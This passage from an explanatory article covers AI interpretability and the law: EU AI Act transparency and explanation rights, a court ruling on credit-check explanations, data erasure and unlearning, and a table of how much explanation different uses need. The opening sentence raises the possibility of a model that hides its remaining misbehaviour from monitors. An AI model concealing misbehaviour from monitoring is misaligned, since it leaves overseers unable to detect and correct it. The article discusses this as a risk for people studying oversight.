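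*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that a model could become safer even as it becomes harder to monitor. The model might misbehave less often but hide the remaining cases better. People would then have less evidence to tell whether this had happened.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them, including their design, training process and number of parameters, and to publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Companies can meet these requirements without knowing how their models store facts.

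The Act is stricter about "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. People seriously affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay will probably limit use of the right to an explanation until the rules apply.

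In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data-protection law entitled an Austrian customer to learn how an automated credit check had used her personal data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract because of the check. The court said that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but that showing how different data would have changed the result might be. By this reasoning, a language model's published weights would not count as an explanation, but a company would not need to trace the model's neurons either. It could change the applicant's income, run the model again and report the difference.

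US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. A language model can easily produce a reason, but it may not be the real one. For example, when Claude explained how it had added two numbers, its explanation had little to do with the method it had used. Running the model again with changed data is a better check, because it tests what the model does instead of relying on its explanation.

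EU law lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, with some exceptions, but this is harder to do when no one can explain how a model stores knowledge. In 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, because it holds only fragments and statistical relationships. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board took a stricter view. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out is insignificant, and that regulators may in some cases order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model.

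Hamburg's argument fits the evidence that no single parameter holds a fact, but a fact spread over many parameters can still be recovered. The Board's test is closer to what people want from erasure. It is also hard to pass, because a company would have to show that nobody could reasonably extract the data, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that current unlearning methods often leave it extractable.

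None of these rules requires a mechanistic account of a model. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it doesn't require such an account either. Requiring one now would amount to a ban on large models, since no company could provide it.

### How much explanation each use needs

Different uses need different grades of explanation, from predicting answers to accounting for everything the model knows:

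| Use | What someone needs to know | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text that a person will check | Whether it saves time | None |
| A narrow medical task | Whether patients do better | Reliable prediction under the conditions of use, from trials |
| Deciding who gets a loan | Which facts about the applicant changed the result | Prediction of how changes affect the result, or better, a simple model anyone can read |
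| Correcting an outdated fact | Whether the change carries over to other questions and leaves other facts alone | The components involved, plus tests in many forms |
| Investigating an incident | What the model was using at the time | The components, and ideally the steps, for that one case |
| Removing dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights | Whether any route to it remains | The storage scheme and every route, unless the developer kept the knowledge out of training |
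| Certifying that a model holds no dangerous knowledge | Everything the model stores and can work out from it | A full explanation |

The first three uses can go ahead without mechanistic interpretability if people do the testing, which they often don't. Current methods can help with the next two, but may give an investigator only part of the answer. Existing explanations are far from adequate for the last two. A developer that publishes a model's weights can say which data it left out and which attempts to extract dangerous knowledge failed, but it can't honestly promise that the knowledge isn't there.
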